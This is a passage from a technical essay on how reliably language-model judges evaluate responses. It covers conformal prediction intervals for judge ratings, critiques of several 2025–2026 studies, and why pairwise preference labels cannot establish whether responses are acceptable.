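A valid bound on a judge's error rate does not guarantee a reliable ranking of models. Suppose that two models are equally good and that ten of a judge's 100 accepted verdicts are wrong. If the errors are random, they roughly cancel out. But if the judge favours longer answers and one model writes them, all ten errors may favour that model, which then appears to win 60 to 40 instead of tying 50 to 50.

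Abstention can also distort the comparison, because the accepted pairs are not a random sample. If one model wins narrowly on most prompts and loses badly on a few, the judge may abstain on the narrow wins and accept the clear losses. A developer who wants to rank models can have people label a random sample of the pairs the judge declined, and weight those labels to represent all the declined pairs. The developer can also check for bias towards one model by counting how many of the judge's errors on accepted pairs favour each model.

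## Prediction intervals for a model judge's rating of one response

A model judge can rate a single response, typically from 1 to 5, instead of choosing between two. Conformal prediction can turn this rating into a range that contains the human rating at least 90% of the time. The range applies to one response, as in work on factual answers, but the value it has to contain is a human opinion, like a preference label.

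In the simplest version, the nonconformity score is the distance between the judge's rating ŷ and the human rating y:

s = |ŷ − y|

The threshold q is the k-th smallest distance in the calibration set, with the same k as before. The prediction set for a new response contains every rating within q of the judge's rating. Suppose the judge and the human raters agree on 40 of 99 calibration responses, differ by one point on 52, and differ by two points on 7. With α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest distance, which is 1. If the judge rates a new summary 4, the set is {3, 4, 5}.

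The set covers the human rating, which is not the same as correctness. If a summary wrongly says that the Suez Canal opened in 1867, raters may still give it 5 for fluency, and the set {3, 4, 5} then counts as a success. Even a rating for factual consistency reflects only the errors that the raters noticed.

### Intervals from the judge's probabilities

Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared nine ways of building such intervals. They used 1,600 news summaries from SummEval and 1,400 dialogue summaries from DialSumm. Three people had rated each summary for consistency with the source, coherence, fluency and relevance. Each interval was meant to contain the average of the three ratings, which could be a fraction such as 4.33 or 4.67. The researchers also used four sets of about 200 reasoning examples each, with whole-number ratings.

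The methods use the probabilities that the judge gives to each rating from 1 to 5, either alone or with the rating it writes. Most learn from graded examples how these probabilities relate to human ratings, so they can correct a judge that is regularly too harsh. One method, CQR, predicts a lower and an upper limit and moves both outward or inward by the same calibrated amount. Another, R2CCP, divides the scale into bins and trains a small neural network to predict the probability of each bin. R2CCP keeps the values whose estimated probability density reaches a calibrated threshold. These values can form separate pieces, which the researchers joined into one interval.

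They considered R2CCP the best compromise between interval width and coverage. The table gives its average width and then its coverage on SummEval, with a 90% coverage target and 30 random splits of the data into halves. An interval covering the whole rating scale has a width of 4.

| Judge | Consistency | Coherence | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.69, 90.9% | 2.62, 89.6% | 0.92, 89.4% | 1.97, 89.7% |
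| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.69, 90.4% | 2.30, 90.1% | 0.89, 90.1% | 2.00, 89.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.61, 90.7% | 2.44, 89.5% | 0.95, 90.2% | 1.98, 90.5% |

Coverage is close to the target, but the coherence intervals span more than half the scale. A larger judge did not narrow them. In a separate test with five wordings of the prompt, the intervals averaged about 3 points wide for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

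The narrow fluency intervals are weak evidence that the judges can assess fluency. Nearly all the summaries are fluent, so a short interval near the top of the scale will usually contain the human rating, regardless of how the judge rated that summary. GPT-4o mini's fluency ratings differed from the human ratings by 1.98 points on average, with a rank correlation of only 0.22. Using the midpoint of the interval as a corrected rating reduced the average error to 0.49 but raised the correlation only to 0.33. An average of the possible ratings weighted by the judge's probabilities, with no calibration, gave a correlation of 0.32.

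Intervals that depend so much on the usual human rating do not transfer well to other datasets. When calibrated on SummEval, the consistency intervals contained the human rating for only 18% to 24% of the DialSumm summaries.

On the reasoning examples, R2CCP's coverage was only 84% to 88%, and another method's fell to 69%. This shortfall is too large to be due to chance over 30 splits. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the samples were too small, but a small calibration set does not lower a valid method's average coverage. One possible cause is that some methods were fitted and calibrated on the same examples, which violates an assumption of the coverage theorem.

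The study also includes a human baseline, an interval around the rating of one randomly chosen annotator. The authors conclude that R2CCP consistently matches or beats this baseline, but on coherence the human intervals were narrower and had higher coverage (2.0 points wide with 95.6% coverage, compared with 2.2 to 2.7 points and 86% to 90% for the judges). The annotator has an advantage because the target average includes the annotator's own rating. On the other hand, the human intervals apparently extend past the ends of the scale, since their average widths are exact multiples of two thirds of a point. Cutting them off at 5 would have made them narrower.

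### Rounding to possible ratings

An interval from 2.2 to 3.9 is hard to interpret if people can only give whole numbers. Sheng and colleagues therefore move each end to the nearest possible rating, which here gives 2 to 4. For averages of three ratings, 4.6 to 4.9 becomes 4.67 to 5.

Rounding the ends of an interval to possible ratings cannot reduce coverage, because an end that moves inward excludes no possible rating and an end that moves outward adds one. With Qwen2.5 72B on one of the reasoning sets, rounding raised one method's coverage from 86.0% to 95.5%, while the average width stayed at 1.91.

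This improvement can make the intervals less precise without increasing their average width. The interval from 2.2 to 3.9 contains only one possible rating, 3, but the rounded interval, from 2 to 4, contains three. The average width can still stay the same if other intervals shrink slightly. The number of possible ratings in each interval is therefore a better measure of precision than its width.

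### Combining several judges

Because judges differ, Liu (2026), in *Robust Conformal Consensus*, proposes merging their intervals. The method averages the lower ends and the upper ends, giving more weight to judges that have been more reliable. It then calibrates the merged interval on separate examples, using the score

s = max(L − y, y − U)

where L and U are the merged ends. This score is positive if the human rating is outside the interval and negative if it is strictly inside. The method adds the calibrated threshold to both sides. For example, three equally weighted judges with intervals of 3.0–4.2, 3.4–4.6 and 3.8–5.0 give a merged interval of 3.4–4.6. A threshold of 0.2 widens it to 3.2–4.8.

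The second calibration guarantees coverage even if the judges' own intervals are poor, as long as the weights come from other data. Liu tested the method on the same datasets with the same three judges, using 40% of the data to calibrate each judge, 10% for the second calibration and the rest for testing. These are the R2CCP results on SummEval:

| | Consistency | Coherence | Fluency | Relevance |
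|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged intervals | 0.66, 90.7% | 2.44, 89.8% | 0.92, 90.0% | 1.98, 90.0% |
| Plain average of the three judges' results (calculated) | 0.66, 90.7% | 2.45, 89.8% | 0.92, 89.9% | 1.98, 90.0% |

The merged intervals are no better than those from a single judge picked at random. Liu argues that they are more robust because, with one method on a reasoning dataset, they had 74.0% coverage, while the worst single judge's intervals had 72.7%. But the best single judge's had 76.5%, and picking a judge at random would also beat the worst judge on average.

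Coverage of 74.0% is also hard to reconcile with the method, since the second calibration should have raised it to about 90%. It is unclear why the single-judge figures are identical to those of Sheng and colleagues, who calibrated on half of the data. The guarantee for merged intervals is sound, but these experiments do not show that merging helps.

### Ratings and choices for the same summaries

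In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) collected both ratings and pairwise choices for the same summaries, eight for each of 30 SummEval documents. Four judges rated every summary from 1 to 5 on each of the four criteria, and chose the better summary in every pair, with three repetitions. For the ratings, Gupta and Kumar used the simple distance score and rounded the average human rating to a whole number.

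The average set sizes at a 90% target, out of five possible ratings, were:

| Judge | Relevance | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.17 | 4.51 | 4.76 | 4.99 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.82 | 3.04 | 4.97 | 4.93 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.99 | 3.62 | 4.48 | 4.76 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 3.06 | 4.47 | 4.98 | 4.99 |
| Average | 3.01 | 3.91 | 4.80 | 4.92 |

Coverage ranged from 92.8% to 100%, often well above the target, because whole-number distances have many ties. In the opening example, the 80th smallest distance is also 1, so lowering the target from 90% to 80% would not change the sets. The same happened here with Llama's relevance ratings, whose sets averaged 2.82 values at both levels.

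Gupta and Kumar conclude that judges are unreliable on fluency and consistency, but Sheng and colleagues found their narrowest intervals on these criteria, using the same benchmark and two of the same judges. The choice of nonconformity score probably explains much of the difference. If a judge rates every summary 3 for fluency and people rate every one 5, the distance between the ratings is always 2. A simple score based on that distance gives an interval that extends 2 points either side of 3 and so includes all five ratings. A learned method moves the interval to the top of the scale and keeps it short. Neither result shows whether the judge can tell a fluent summary from a clumsy one.

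### Whether set size identifies difficult documents

Gupta and Kumar also propose using the size of a set to decide whether to trust the rating of a particular summary. With the simple distance score, however, every summary in a test shares one threshold for a given judge and criterion. The size of the set then depends only on where the judge's rating falls on the scale:

| Judge's rating | Set size, threshold 1 | Set size, threshold 2 | Set size, threshold 3 |
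|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 or 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Two summaries with the same rating get sets of the same size, even if one is harder to judge. The paper recommends trusting the judge when the set has at most two values. At a threshold of 1, that means trusting every rating of 1 or 5.

Their main evidence is a rank correlation of 0.576 between set size and the judge's error, over 1,918 ratings from all judges and criteria. Within each criterion, the correlation is much weaker: 0.34 for consistency, 0.16 for coherence, 0.15 for fluency and −0.01 for relevance. Pooling the criteria creates much of the correlation, because each criterion's threshold comes from the judge's errors on that criterion. If errors are 0 or 1 on relevance and 2 or 3 on fluency, fluency gets a higher threshold and larger sets. Larger sets then go with larger errors in the pooled data,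 even if size is unrelated to error within each criterion.

The highest reported correlation for a single judge and criterion is 0.65, for Qwen on consistency. This correlation could occur even if set size adds no information beyond the judge's ratings. If people give most summaries a 5, the judge's ratings of 5 are usually right, and they also get the smallest sets because 5 is at the end of the scale.

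Judges also tended to have larger sets for the same summaries. The correlation between two judges' set sizes averaged 0.32 to 0.38 on every criterion except coherence, where it averaged 0.10. Gupta and Kumar take this as evidence that set size measures a document's difficulty, but judges that give similar ratings will have sets of similar sizes however hard the documents are. The highest correlation, 0.81, was between GPT-4o mini and Mistral on fluency. Both judges' sets averaged 4.99 of the five possible values, so only a few summaries can have had smaller sets.

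To reflect difficulty, the score would have to use something that varies between summaries with the same rating, such as the spread of the judge's probabilities. Gupta and Kumar mention such scores as a possible improvement.

### Several summaries of one document

The 240 summaries come from 30 documents, and summaries of the same document may be hard to rate for the same reasons. Gupta and Kumar describe their calibration and test sets as random halves but don't say whether they kept each document's summaries together. If they split the summaries individually, nearly every document would have summaries in both halves, since the chance of all eight landing in the same half was about 0.7%. The measured coverage would then apply to new summaries of these documents, but a developer usually needs coverage on new documents.

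*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) explains why ordinary split conformal prediction has no guarantee for a new group, and gives a correction. With K calibration groups, each group gets a total weight of 1/(K+1), divided equally among its members. The remaining 1/(K+1) goes to an infinite score. The threshold is the lowest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 1−α.

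With 15 calibration documents and eight summaries each, every summary has a weight of 1/128. For 90% coverage, the threshold is the 116th smallest of the 120 distances, compared with the 109th under the ordinary rule. For 95% coverage, the threshold is infinite because the 15 documents have only 15/16, or 93.75%, of the total weight. Gupta and Kumar report 95% sets that average as few as 2.98 values, but 15 documents are too few to guarantee 95% coverage for new documents without further assumptions.

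### Cycles in the pairwise choices

Counting cycles (A over B, B over C and C over A) in the judge's pairwise choices is a check that needs no human ratings. Eight summaries form 56 groups of three. Tossing a coin for each pair would make 25% of these groups cyclic on average.

The table shows the results for coherence. The third column is the share of documents that would have a cycle if each triple were independently cyclic at the judge's overall rate. The last column is Kendall's τ between the human ranking of the eight summarisation systems and the judge's ranking, which orders them by share of pairs won. τ is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they agree on half of the pairs of systems.

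| Judge | Cyclic triples | Documents with a cycle | Expected if independent (calculated) | Agreement with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8% | 33% | 36% | 0.571 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.4% | 47% | 55% | 0.714 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.2% | 50% | 71% | 0.643 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% | 50% | 90% | 0.071 |

Gupta and Kumar emphasise that although the overall rate of cycles is low, a third to a half of the documents contain at least one. Much of this contrast arises because each document's eight summaries form 56 triples in which a cycle could occur. Llama's cycles affect about as many documents as they would if they occurred independently. Mistral's are more concentrated, and on its worst document 17 triples were cyclic, out of a maximum possible 20. Some concentration is normal, since reversing a single choice between the best and worst summaries can create six cycles.

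A judge can also be consistent and wrong. For example, a judge that always chose the longer summary would produce no cycles. About 96% of Mistral's triples had no cycles, but its ranking of the systems agreed with the human ranking on only 15 of 28 pairs. Reversing the fewest choices needed to remove every cycle improved Llama's agreement with the human ranking by one pair, reduced GPT-4o mini's by one and left the other two judges' agreement unchanged.

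Gupta and Kumar argue that the ratings and the choices both show that the criterion matters more than the judge, but the cycles in the choices do not support this well. Averaged over the four judges, 2.1% of triples were cyclic for relevance and for coherence, 2.2% for consistency and 2.9% for fluency. Averaged over the four criteria, the rate varied more between judges, from 1.6% for Llama to 3.5% for Mistral. Consistency and relevance had almost the same rate of cycles, although the prediction sets for consistency were nearly two values larger.

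## Whether one kind of reliability can be inferred from the other

Suppose a model judge agrees with people on 95% of pairs. A developer might conclude that the responses it picks are nearly always acceptable, but this does not follow. Nor does a reliable check on single responses reveal which of two responses people will prefer. People can agree or split over a pair whether both responses are acceptable or neither is, as these answers to the Suez Canal question illustrate:

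| | Most people prefer the same response | People are evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| Both acceptable | "It opened in 1869" and "1869, as any child knows" | "1869" and "In 1869" |
| Neither acceptable | "1867" and "1769" | "1867" and "1871" |

Nearly everyone would choose the polite answer over the rude one, and 1867 over 1769. The preference labels for the two pairs look alike, even though both answers in the first pair give the right year and both answers in the second give a wrong one.

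Clear preferences between responses of similar accuracy are easy to find. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants agreed with an AI's annotations about as often as with a human's when they judged them sentence by sentence. Overall, however, 43.9% preferred the AI's and 23.4% the human's, apparently because of style and structure. A model may also pick a winner without consistently preferring either response. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o mini's separate ratings of two responses differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 on average. It still picked winners when it had to choose, but on many questions with nearly equal ratings, the winner changed when the researchers repeated the comparison.

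Preference and acceptability are linked when exactly one of the two responses is acceptable. Given "1869" and "1867", for example, people who know the date will choose the right one. How much a developer can learn about acceptability from preferences therefore depends on how common such pairs are, which preference labels do not record.

### Why preference labels leave the level of quality open

The argument that acceptability cannot be inferred from preferences has three premises:

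1. A preference label depends only on how the two responses compare.
2. A response is acceptable if its own quality reaches some standard.
3. Both responses to a prompt can be better or worse by the same amount without any change in how they compare.

If all three hold, the same labels could occur whether the responses are good or bad, so a method that uses only the labels must give the same answer in both cases.

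The Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the gap between two quality values into a preference probability, makes this exact. Let a response be acceptable if its quality value is at least 0:

| Quality of A and B | People who prefer A | Acceptable responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 73% | both |
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 73% | A only |
| −0.5 and −1.5 | 73% | neither |

The gap is 1 in every row, so the preference is always 73%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the amount added to both values can differ from prompt to prompt, and therefore calls a reward model trained on such labels "not an absolute measurement device". A million labels per prompt would measure the 73% very precisely but still not distinguish the three rows. To be valid in all three cases, a lower bound on the share of acceptable responses has to be 0 practically always.

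The first premise is the easiest to doubt. People may choose more carelessly when both responses are bad, and their labels would then carry some information about how good the responses are. But the developer could use that information only after learning how carelessness relates to acceptability, which requires graded responses. The formula also overstates what preferences reveal, because it puts preference and acceptability on one scale. A reader who does not know when the canal opened may prefer a fluent answer with the wrong year, so preferences can mislead even about which of two responses is more acceptable.

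### Steady preferences under a rising standard

A shift close to the one in the table has happened on Chatbot Arena, where voters can also answer "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024, using only pairs of models whose versions had not changed. On average, 17.1% of votes were "both are bad", and for the same pair of models this share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

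Preferences between the models barely moved in 2024. Among votes that named a winner, the stronger model's share changed by 0.00 points a month, and the 95% interval for the change over the whole 7.4 months was −1.9 to 1.9 points. Over the same months, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points, which could not be seen from the votes with a winner alone.

The pattern is less consistent in 2023, when the stronger model's share fell by several points, but 92% of the votes date from 2024. Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to voters becoming harder to satisfy. The rise also appears when they compare the same voter at different times, and it remains after they control for the language, length and difficulty of the prompt. The log contains no prompt text, so they cannot rule out every change in what people asked.

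Relative progress can also occur without absolute progress. By the Arena's ratings, an average model from August 2024 should score 78% against one from May 2023. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last.

These results also imply that if "acceptable" means that a user is satisfied, a calibration set from 2023 would have been out of date in 2024, even for an unchanged model. It would not have gone out of date for this reason if responses were judged by comparison with a reference date.

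### A count of 100 pairs

Suppose that of 100 pairs, 30 have two acceptable responses, 40 have one and 30 have none. People choose the acceptable response in all 40 pairs that have only one. A judge agrees with people on 95 pairs, and two of its five disagreements are among those 40. The judge therefore picks an acceptable response in 68 pairs, made up of the 30 with two acceptable responses and 38 of the 40 with one.

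The other three errors make no difference, because the judge chose between two acceptable responses or two unacceptable ones. Even a judge that always agreed with people would reach only 70. With other mixes of pairs, the same 95% agreement is compatible with almost any result:

| Pairs with two, one and no acceptable responses | Acceptable picks by a judge with 95 agreements |
|---|---|
| 90, 10, 0 | 95 to 100 |
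| 30, 40, 30 | 65 to 70 |
| 0, 10, 90 | 5 to 10 |
| 0, 0, 100 | 0 |

The ranges depend on how many of the five errors occur in pairs with one acceptable response.

The calculation also shows what a developer would have to add. The judge picks an unacceptable response only if the pair has no acceptable one, the judge disagrees with people, or people themselves prefer the unacceptable one when the other is acceptable. So

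P(pick is unacceptable) ≤ P(no acceptable response) + P(judge disagrees) + P(people choose wrongly)

In the example this gives 30% + 5% + 0% = 35%, close to the true 32%. The largest term is the miss rate of a prediction set that contains both responses. Sets of sampled answers come with a bound on this miss rate, but estimating the rate requires graded responses.

When voters can reject both responses, they do so often enough to matter. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports 1,291 valid votes over four days, of which 1,003 named a winner, 159 were ties and 129 (10%) were "both are bad". Studies of model judges often keep only the votes with a winner, which removes these rejections from the data. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark about when an assistant should use remembered user preferences, two annotators marked every acceptable reply in 400 situations. Both found none in 20 situations, and at least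 one found none in 46, but a forced choice would have produced a winner in all of them.

### From acceptability to preference

The reverse inference fails because a perfect check on single responses can rank the responses in only the 40 pairs where one passes and the other does not. In the other 60 pairs, both responses pass or both fail. If the developer tossed a coin for those, the result would match people's choices on about 40 + 30 = 70 pairs.

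A check with finer grades would do better, but even accurate grades can rank responses poorly. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, one at a time. The scores correlated with reference scores at 0.47 overall but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. The response with the highest score was the best one 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick.

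The overall correlation was higher because 81% of the variance in the reference scores lay between prompts. Some prompts got good responses from every model and others got bad ones, and GPT-5 could often distinguish the two kinds of prompt. Preferences between responses to the same prompt concern only the remaining 19%. That share is probably low because three of the four responses came from one model, Llama 3.3 70B.

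Rescaling five other judges' scores to match the reference scores raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average. It did not help the judges pick better responses, because the order of the responses stayed the same.

Direct comparison detected differences that separate scores missed. GPT-5 gave both responses the same score in 59.8% of 7,000 pairs, but judged them tied in only 3.9% when it saw them together. Where its scores tied but the reference scores differed, its direct choices were right 78.5% of the time.

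The two abilities may still be related. Landesberg's five other judges ranked in the same order on overall correlation and on how much they gained from picking responses, with GPT-5.2 first and Llama 3.3 70B last. Five judges are few, but it is reasonable to expect a judge that is good at one task to be good at the other. A developer can use this when choosing which judge to test, but it does not provide an error bound for the untested task.

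### Different units and different abstentions

A developer who has both kinds of data also needs to keep the calibrations apart:

| | Acceptability of a response | Preference between two responses |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict is right if it matches | a reference or an expert's check | the choice of a stated group of people |
| Exchangeable unit | a prompt with its response or responses | a prompt with its pair of responses |
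| The system abstains when | no response scores high enough | the judge has no clear favourite |

A judge can abstain when both responses are reliable and give a verdict when neither is. SCOPE, the single-judge method that asks about each pair in both orders, would normally abstain on "1869" and "In 1869" because neither is better, even though a user could safely rely on either. It would probably accept a verdict on "1867" and "1769", where the user should rely on neither. A developer who treated abstentions as warnings about the responses would therefore flag the first pair and miss the second.

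The exchangeable unit matters because a few responses form many overlapping pairs. Eight responses to one prompt form 28 pairs, and each response appears in seven of them. If the judge misreads one response, all seven verdicts involving it may be wrong. Gupta and Kumar's 30 documents, with eight summaries each, give 840 pairs per judge and criterion, but these are far from 840 independent observations.

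Exact binomial limits, such as those in *Trust or Escalate*, assume independence. If a judge made no errors on 840 independent pairs, the 95% upper limit on its error rate would be 0.36%. But if the pairs came from 30 documents, with 28 pairs each, the judge could in the worst case be either right on all of a document's pairs or wrong on all of them. The data would then amount to only 30 observations, and the limit would be 9.5%. Drawing one pair at random from each document avoids the problem but discards most of the labels. Landesberg kept dependent responses together by resampling whole prompts to compute his confidence intervals.

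*Conformal Prediction for Dyadic Regression Under Complex Missingness* (Lunde, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that conformal coverage can hold under a weaker condition than independence for networks such as trade between countries. The paper assumes joint exchangeability, meaning that relabelling the items does not change the distribution of the data. This is weaker than assuming that the pairs are exchangeable. If responses A and B swap names, the pairs A–C and B–C still share C, whereas an arbitrary reordering of pairs could replace them with two that have no response in common.

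Lunde and colleagues calibrate on all the observed pairs and prove that the coverage guarantee holds for an observed pair despite the dependence between pairs. It can hold even when the choice of pairs to observe depends on the data, provided that this choice also treats the items symmetrically. This would support coverage for another pair of responses from the same collection, but to cover a new prompt, the developer still has to treat each calibration prompt as a group, as with several summaries of one document.

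### Preference and correctness on the same responses

An obvious objection is that people and model judges tend to prefer correct answers. On problems with a checkable answer, model judges usually do. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) reports how often a majority of judge verdicts favoured the correct solution when the other was incorrect:

| Problems | Solutions by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Solutions by GPT-5.2 |
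|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 89.5% | 85.6% |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 85.2% | 82.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 83.7% | 78.4% |
| Chess | 92.3% | 87.9% |

The judges, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, could recognise many correct solutions by stronger models. But the table covers only pairs with exactly one correct solution. In the 100-pair example, accuracy between 78.4% and 92.3% on the 40 such pairs would give 61 to 67 acceptable picks overall. The total cannot exceed 70 because 30 pairs have no acceptable response.

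A judge can also rank responses correctly but give them the wrong scores. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) studied models that tend to rate documents as more relevant to a search than they are. When the same models compared two documents and reached a clear verdict, even the worst of them was right more than 85% of the time. They reached no clear verdict on about 24% to 45% of the pairs. Their confidence was almost no help in finding the errors. On one dataset, Gemma's confidence averaged 0.979 when it was right and 0.964 when it was wrong.

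Evidence for human preferences is weaker, because people often cannot check the facts. *JudgeBench* (2024) labels its pairs of responses by objective correctness instead of preference, partly because crowd workers struggle to judge such difficult responses reliably and in reasonable time. *Search Arena* (2025), which collects over 12,000 votes on models that search the web, does not treat the preferred response as the correct one. In a sample of its votes, excluding ties, three experts agreed with users 68% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices.

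*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked the facts in 50 cases from a preference study. Only 12 responses made factual claims, and nine of these contained at least one error. In two cases the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. The sample is tiny, but it also shows how much catching errors depends on the user. An expert on Italian comics kept questioning the model until they found that some of its answers were made up.

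People do penalise errors they can see. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human voters were less likely to choose an answer to a research question if its citations did not match its reference list. Length also had an estimated effect of 21.4% on the win rate. Differences in content, as measured in the study, had no significant effect.

Preferences are useful evidence of correctness when the judge can verify the answer. The strength of that evidence varies by task, and the developer has to measure it on graded responses, so collecting preferences doesn't remove the need for grading.

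### Anchor responses and the option to reject both

Another objection is that comparisons can reveal the level of quality if the quality of one response is known. Suppose the developer adds an anchor response that is just acceptable, with a quality value of 0. People would prefer a response with a value of 1.5 to the anchor 82% of the time, and one with a value of −0.5 only 38% of the time. Any response that people prefer to the anchor more than half the time is acceptable.

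This restores the level, but someone must first judge the anchor to be just acceptable, and that judgment is an acceptability label. Each prompt also needs its own anchor, since the unknown constant can differ between prompts. Comparing responses across prompts can reduce the number of anchors, because enough such comparisons put all the prompts on one scale and leave only one constant unknown. For these comparisons, people have to decide, for instance, whether an answer about the canal is better than an answer about tax law. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that cross-prompt comparisons improved reward models, particularly when the responses to each prompt were similar.

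An anchor also works only if preference and acceptability follow the same scale. If the anchor is the correct answer "1869", a reader who does not know the date may well prefer the incorrect answer "The canal opened in November 1867, after ten years of construction".

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, use the option of rejecting every response as the anchor. They give rejection a quality value of 0, so that

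P(choose response i) = e^(Rᵢ) / (1 + Σ e^(Rⱼ))

where the sum runs over all the responses on offer and the 1 stands for rejection. With values of 1.5 and 0.5, people reject both responses 14% of the time, and with −0.5 and −1.5 they do so 55% of the time. In both cases 73% of those who choose a response choose the better one. The rejections thus supply the missing information.

A response counts as acceptable if R is above 0, meaning that people would choose it over rejection more often than not. In a film-review sentiment test, a system that withheld responses below a calibrated threshold made 70% fewer false acceptances than one that always returned the highest-scoring response. This supports the argument about pairwise labels, since the gain came from adding a judgment of whether a response is acceptable, which ordinary preference labels lack. However, that judgment reflects what the rater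 finds good enough, which may not match a factual check.

Anchors can also correct for a changing standard. Chen and colleagues used votes on other models that had not changed to estimate how much harsher voters had become each month, then subtracted this from the votes on the model in question. This reduced the average upward trend in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. The correction makes verdicts from different months comparable, but the developer still has to choose which month's standard to apply.

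### Reward models as scores

Preference data can still help produce a guarantee about acceptability, because a reward model trained on preferences can supply the score for a method such as conformal alignment.

Some reward models separate correct from incorrect answers well. *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025) compared model solutions to school mathematics problems with the reference solutions. A reward model based on Llama 3.1 70B scored an incorrect solution above the reference in 136 of 4,919 evaluations, or 2.76%. But those evaluations include correct solutions, which could not produce this error. If a tenth of the solutions were incorrect, the model would have scored about 28% of them above the reference.

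Ranking responses to one prompt is also easier than setting a threshold for all prompts. Suppose a reward model scores the correct answer to one question 3 and the incorrect answer 1, while for another question it scores the correct answer 0 and the incorrect answer −2. It ranks both pairs correctly, but any common threshold that excludes the incorrect answer scoring 1 also excludes the correct answer scoring 0.

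*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) helps to explain why this happens. It studies training data in which the preferred response is the best of N samples. In its simplest case, where the other response is an independent sample, training recovers a reward that agrees with the true one on every comparison. For a model with many possible responses, this learned reward works out as approximately

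(N − 1) ln F + constant

where F is the share of the model's responses to that prompt that are worse. A response better than 90% of the alternatives therefore gets the same reward whether the model nearly always answers that prompt correctly or nearly always gets it wrong.

With a score like this, a conformal method will withhold many good responses, but its error bound remains valid as long as the calibration labels show whether each response is acceptable. The bound means something different if the developer labels every preferred response acceptable and every other response unacceptable to reduce grading work. Half of all responses then count as acceptable, however good or bad the model is. In the 100 pairs, 30 of the preferred responses are unacceptable and 30 of the others are acceptable, so 60 of the 200 labels are wrong.
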